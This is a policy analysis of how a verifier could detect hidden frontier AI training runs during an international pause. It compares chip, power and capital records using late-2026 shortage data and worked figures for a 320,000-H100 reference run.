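Suppose a company has received 500,000 H100-equivalents, can afford to run 600,000, and has 400 MW of power. At 1 kW per chip, it has enough power to run 400,000. Power is the binding constraint, and the other 100,000 chips sit in storage. Another 100 MW would let the company run them, but another 100,000 chips would also go into storage.

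The largest owners could start the reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP without running short of chips, power or capital, because its 320,000 H100s are a small share of their chips. Which of these inputs is scarce matters to the verifier because it affects how many unused chips the 320,000 could be hidden among.

### What was scarce in late 2026

Chip makers were still selling everything they could produce. Nvidia told investors in November that demand exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity had more than tripled in six months, to $390 billion, and it attributed the latest rise mainly to memory. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that analysts expect high-bandwidth memory supply to meet only about 60% of demand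 at the end of 2027. TSMC's most advanced lines were also full. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), did not expect the shortage to ease fully for at least two years.

The evidence for a power shortage is just as strong. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centers will be 32 GW short through 2028, about a third of what they need. The estimate already counts on-site generators and fuel cells, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. At 1 kW each, 32 GW would run 32 million H100-equivalents, or a hundred reference clusters. Scenari Economici's *Allarme di Morgan Stanley*, an Italian blog post, says the bank raised its estimate to 38 GW on October 26. The bank also wrote that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are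 places to put them", according to The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*.

Amazon is the best-documented case. Internal emails described in Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) show that in August it expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks before their data centers were ready, followed by about $3 billion a month. Some of its buildings had room for more racks but no electricity for them. At $50,000 for a chip and its share of the server, $5 billion buys 100,000 Blackwell chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than three quarters of a reference cluster. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the emails don't prove that all the racks are idle. Amazon says keeping finished hardware near its destination is good practice.

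Chips that their owners have bought but can't use are called "dark GPUs". Singh (2026), in *Explained*, lists unfinished buildings and poor system design as causes, as well as a lack of power. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips are in storage or without power. At the same $50,000 per chip, that is 10 to 15 million H100-equivalents, or 22% to 33% of the 46 million that the world may have had in September. Epoch's figures imply that 20% to 40% of the stock was not yet running at the end of 2025, so much of Zitron's total could be ordinary installation delay.

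Money was short for some companies but not for others. In October, bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default, while investors charged Meta and Alphabet only modestly more interest than before, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta still planned to spend $745 billion in 2026, according to CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину»* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting.

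Chips and power can both look scarce because a company without enough power may still order chips to keep its place in the queue. Nvidia's orders may therefore exceed what its customers can run, which suggests that power is the tighter limit for at least some large American cloud companies. For weaker companies, the tighter limit is probably capital, although the shortages are connected. Mint's *AI spending vs returns* reports that about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data center in New Mexico came under stress after delays in getting power permits. In China, chips are probably the tighter limit, since official Nvidia exports have stopped and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory holds back domestic production.

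### The published case for counting chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to base verification on computing power. Frontier AI requires it, and large clusters are physical and hard to hide. Governments can deny someone chips much more easily than data or algorithms. Inspectors can measure computing power, and few companies supply it.

The Board makes this case for computing as a whole, and the author extends it to power and capital below. Power has some of the same advantages, because frontier training needs it and meters can measure it. But thousands of power stations supply it, and most customers use it for something else. Money is just as necessary and even less specific to AI.

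One of the Board's arguments weakens when power is scarce. A running cluster gives off heat and needs a large electricity supply, unlike a chip in a box.

Treaty proposals also focus on chips. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include monitoring of electricity use, and only two include financial intelligence.

Four questions help compare chips, power and capital. Can inspectors count the input? Does a pause visibly change how much of it is in use? Does the evidence arrive early enough to matter? Can a cheat stockpile the input or find a substitute?

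### If chips are binding

When chips are the scarce input, owners can rent out every chip they have. At $2 per chip-hour, withholding 320,000 H100s from customers for 90 days would cost a company about $1.4 billion in lost rent, and its sales staff and accountants would want to know where that capacity had gone.

A shortage also makes it harder to take chips from the supply chain unnoticed. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's packaging capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026. If each wafer yields about 15 Blackwell-size chips (a rough assumption), the 128,000 needed for a new reference cluster would take about two and a half days of that capacity. That is a small share, but another customer would have to go without those chips. Memory makers would also have trouble meeting the extra demand from stock. *AI spending surge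 could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns* (Kim, 2026) reports a brokerage estimate that Samsung and SK hynix had less than ten days' worth of stock left in the third quarter.

TSMC aims to reach 227,000 wafers a month in 2027. If it succeeds and memory makers keep up, the same diversion will take just over a day of capacity, and customers may no longer be short of chips. A verifier who relies on buyers to complain about missing deliveries would then hear fewer complaints.

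Chips can sit idle even when they are scarce. A survey of tens of thousands of company clusters by Cast AI, a cloud software vendor, found average GPU use of 5%, according to TechRadar's *Billions are being poured into AI hardware that sits unused*. Companies reserve chips in case they need them later, which makes the shortage worse. Cast AI has a commercial interest in finding waste, and these clusters differ from those of frontier developers. But the result shows that unaccounted-for chip-hours may go unnoticed even in a shortage, when a missing chip stands out.

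A cheat could try to use the computing time that other tenants reserve but don't use. If companies held a million H100-equivalents in such clusters and used 5% of their capacity, the unused 95% would be enough for almost three reference clusters. But much of it is probably spread over small clusters with many tenants, which would be very difficult to link into one training run. A government that controlled a large cloud company could arrange the reservations to make the idle chips easier to link. The account would then have to record how busy each chip was as well as who had reserved it.

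If several frontier developers released their training chips during a pause, rental prices should fall, and anyone could see it. Amazon's cloud business cited supply and demand when it raised its price for reserved blocks of H200s by 15% in January 2026. But a reference cluster of 320,000 H100s has only about 0.7% of the estimated world stock, so a hidden run on one would hardly affect prices.

Scarcity also makes a complete shutdown expensive. The owner of a million H100s gives up $17.5 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour, and customers who can't get enough computing will ask why those chips are off. Governments would come under pressure to permit inference. If they did, the verifier could no longer rely on near-zero power readings and would need workload checks that engineers are still developing. Negotiators who begin a pause during a chip shortage should therefore expect the complete shutdown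 to be short.

### If power is binding

An idle cluster is good evidence of a pause only if the owner would otherwise have used it. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a party is cheating, then finds that it has a large idle cluster. In a chip shortage, an honest party might have such a cluster 90% of the time and a cheat only 20% of the time, because the cheat needs the chips. Finding the cluster lowers the estimated chance of cheating to about 5%. In a power shortage, a cheat might have idle chips 80% of the time because it lacks the power to run them, so the same finding lowers the estimate only to about 18%.

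If chips are scarce in China and power is scarce in the United States, an idle Chinese cluster is better evidence of a pause than an equally idle American one. An American company could show Chinese inspectors switched-off racks without proving that it had given anything up.

Stored chips also shorten breakout time. Nvidia says its largest customers got their first Vera Rubin systems into use in about a month, half as long as Blackwell, the previous generation, took. A cheat who had stored such chips before the pause and had a powered building ready could finish the reference run about four months after starting to install them. The cheat would need no new chip deliveries, so chip factory records would reveal nothing during the pause, and only a baseline that included the stored chips would help.

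An owner with newer chips in storage could also swap them for old ones and train faster without using more electricity. A cluster of 320,000 H100s draws 408 MW at the servers' rated power. Blackwell racks with the same total draw would hold about 517,000 H100-equivalents, going by Nvidia's rating for a GB300 rack. The reference run would then take 56 days instead of 90, and the power meter would show no change. Inspectors therefore have to check which chips are in the racks, however good the power records are.

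When power is the scarce input, the verifier's most important list is of energized sites, meaning buildings with a working electricity supply large enough for a big cluster. These sites still have relatively few owners. Morgan Stanley expects major technology companies and specialist cloud providers to account for about 94% of the data center capacity added worldwide in 2026, but expects their share to fall to 57% by 2028, which would make the list harder to maintain.

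The list has to include cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that individual American mines have capacities of up to 500 MW. Even a somewhat smaller mine could power a reference cluster without a new grid connection. The operator would have to install suitable cooling and networks but wouldn't have to wait years for electricity. Former mining companies such as TeraWulf and Cipher have already moved into AI infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026).

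A new site gives much earlier warning because grid connections can take years and construction requires people with scarce skills. An Amazon infrastructure executive reportedly told staff that the company would have to build housing for workers in west Texas because of a shortage of plumbers and electricians. The workers would need to stay for the two or three years the projects take. A secret project of the same size would probably also need many workers for a long time, and any of them could report it.

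Electricity can't be stored in useful amounts for a run of this size. A steady 320 MW for 90 days is 691,000 MWh, far more than any battery installation holds. A cheat could store fuel for generators instead, but would need somewhere to put the generators and the fuel.

A power meter does little to confirm a pause if a company switches straight from training to inference, because its site might use as much power after it complies as before. Companies have a strong incentive to switch during a power shortage, when they lack the electricity to meet customer demand and run the chips they have in storage.

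The power shortage is also moving chips to other countries. Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of the American share of the world's computing capacity from 60% to 55%, and Nvidia plans 2 GW of capacity in Australia by 2027, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself give inspectors access to Australian data centers. The UN Board warns that developers could evade location-based checks by renting data centers in other countries. But a power shortage gives honest companies a reason to rent abroad too, so foreign rentals would be weak evidence of cheating.

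### If capital is binding

Financial records can reveal a large project before anyone builds it. Listed companies tell investors how much they intend to spend, and borrowers often have to explain where the money will go. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed up to $105 billion of credit support for PORTS-Pike, an AI campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A verifier can learn the location and tenant from that disclosure without satellite imagery.

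Plans are less reliable evidence of what exists. At least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned projects credible. A verifier who assumed every announced project would be built would overestimate future capacity and might spend months asking about data centers that nobody was building.

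A fall in spending doesn't prove that a pause is working, either. In October 2026, investors sold AI debt after OpenAI delayed its stock market listing and Anthropic's quarterly sales growth slowed. They also worried about construction delays and power permits. If a training pause had begun the same week, the market would have looked much the same. Spending can also stay high long after training stops, because companies have signed leases and ordered equipment. Nvidia alone expects to pay suppliers $203 billion in its next financial year under existing commitments.

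Public records of purchases arrive late. Nvidia published its results for the quarter ending October 25 in November, so a sale at the start of that quarter first appeared, as part of a total, more than three months later. A buyer that already had a powered building could have nearly finished the reference run by then. Invoices and bank transfers would show the purchase sooner, but the verifier would need confidential access to them.

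State programs are the biggest gap in tracking capital. A government can pay for chips through a secret budget or have a state-owned company buy them under another description, and no shareholder can demand to see the accounts. Inspectors could still look for suppliers that received the money, but they would then be relying on records of chips and construction.

A lack of money also restrains only those who still have to buy chips. Once an owner has the reference cluster, running it at 320 MW for 90 days costs about $41 million in electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, around half a percent of the $8 billion that the chips would cost at $25,000 each. A financial crisis could therefore stop new clusters from being built without stopping training runs on existing ones.

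The bankruptcy of a cloud company could make chips easier for a cheat to get. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it went bankrupt, creditors might sell or lease the chips to the highest bidder, and a buyer with government money could get more than two reference clusters cheaply. A chip registry would have to track every lot sold by a bankruptcy court, as it would an ordinary sale. Chips from small cloud companies that failed might be harder to track, because they could pass through several dealers.

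### The reference run in three accounts

The chip account is the simplest. A 90-day reference run uses 320,000 H100s, or about 128,000 Blackwell chips.

The rule of thumb of 1 kW per H100-equivalent gives a power draw of 320 MW. Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s gives 408 MW. About 20% of a site's electricity goes to cooling, power distribution and conversion, according to an Nvidia executive quoted in TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. Including this share raises the 408 MW to about 510 MW for the whole site.

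Newer chips draw more power each, but the run needs fewer of them. A GB300 rack requires up to 142 kW for 72 chips, or almost 2 kW per chip. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, a run that needs 320,000 H100-equivalents would take about 1,780 racks. These draw 252 MW, or about 316 MW with cooling and other losses. Inspectors should therefore look for a site using between 320 and 510 MW. The 2 kW figure is per physical chip, so multiplying it by 320,000 H100-equivalents would overstate the power needed, at 640 MW.

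City AM's *Half of AI's most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert* puts the price of a high-end GPU at $20,000 to $30,000, without naming a source. At that price, 320,000 H100s would cost $6.4 billion to $9.6 billion, excluding servers, network equipment and the building.

None of these figures would stand out in national or worldwide totals, so the verifier needs records of individual chips, sites and payments. The chips are about 0.7% of the estimated world stock, the power is 1% to 1.6% of Morgan Stanley's projected 32 GW shortfall, and the money is roughly 1% of what the four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

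What those records would show depends on how the cheat got the capacity.

| Source of the capacity | Chip account | Power account | Capital account |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips at a hidden site | 320,000 H100-equivalents left the factory but never reached the register | A new load of 320–510 MW | A purchase of $6.4–9.6 billion, plus the site |
| Chips moved from declared sites | 320,000 missing from their racks | Power use falls at the old sites and rises at a new one | Moving costs and about $1.4 billion in lost rent |
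| Chips used secretly where they are | No change | Little change if they were already busy | Lost rent only, if customers would have paid for them |

In the last case, all three accounts can be accurate and still not reveal the run. A shortage of chips or money would help slightly, because someone might ask about the missing $1.4 billion, but a government could pay the owner.

Comparing the accounts can reveal a problem that none of them shows alone. Suppose a site declares 100,000 Blackwell chips. At 2 kW each, with 20% of the site's electricity going to cooling and losses, it should use at most about 250 MW. If the utility's bills show a steady 400 MW, the extra 150 MW could power about 60,000 undeclared chips, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, almost half a reference cluster. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a factory on the same connection, but inspectors would know to ask about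 the extra power.

### When the pause changes what is scarce

The scarce input may change after a pause begins, sometimes because of the pause itself. Suppose a country has 30 million H100-equivalents but only enough power to run 22 million, so the other 8 million are in storage. The pause halts chip production, as the hardwired plan proposes, but permits inference. Power companies keep connecting sites and each year add enough supply for another 4 million H100-equivalents.

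For the first two years, idle chips are easy to explain because the country lacks power. The verifier has to guard the warehouses and track new power connections. After that, the country has enough power to run every chip it has, so chips become the scarce input, and an owner who leaves a large cluster idle has to give another reason. As old chips fail, sites will have more power than they can use, so a powered site with empty racks would no longer be suspicious. Halting chip production would also make existing chips more valuable, which would give smugglers and dishonest owners more reason to hide them from the verifier.

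A ban on new data centers that left chip factories running could create a large stockpile of uninstalled chips. The world added roughly 13.5 million H100-equivalents in 2025, based on Epoch's estimate that the stock tripled that year. If there were nowhere to install new chips, two years of deliveries at that rate would put 27 million in storage, enough for 84 reference clusters. The stockpile would probably be smaller, because Morgan Stanley expects customers to delay or cancel orders for chips they can't install. But a large one would let companies expand very quickly if the ban ended or a party broke it. Governments that restrict construction should therefore also track chip production.

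If a pause stopped only training, customers would still compete for the same electricity. Stored chips could replace those that had been training, and power might remain the scarce input throughout. If the pause instead required owners to switch clusters off, both chips and electricity would be plentiful. A cheater could then find unused capacity more easily than before the pause, and the verifier would have to rely on seals, meters and chip counts to keep it unused.

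A credible pause could also make capital scarce. Investors who had expected better models might stop lending to companies that depend on those models, and the weakest companies could go bankrupt. That would slow new construction but put more used chips on the market.

The verifier needs a record of how much capacity is already idle when the pause begins, and why. On the first day, each owner should list its unpowered chips, the site intended for each group, and the expected connection date. If a site gets power but the chips meant for it stay in storage, the owner may be observing the pause. If the chips leave storage and don't appear at that site, inspectors have a discrepancy to investigate.

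The table compares the three inputs on the four questions. Entries marked † are the author's reasoning.

| Question | Chips | Power | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, individually, with factory records as a check | Yes at metered sites, but other industries use similar amounts | Partly in published accounts, poorly in state programs † |
| Does a pause visibly change it? | Yes if chips were scarce, much less if many were already idle † | Yes if clusters switch off, hardly if they move to inference | Slowly, and a market slump can look the same † |
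| How soon does the evidence arrive? | Before installation, from production and delivery records | Often years ahead for connections, immediately from meters | Early for plans, often months late for purchases |
| Can a cheat stockpile or replace it? | Yes, by storing chips before the pause | Hard to store, but generators or a former cryptocurrency mine can supply it † | Yes, and the cheat needs little more after buying the chips † |
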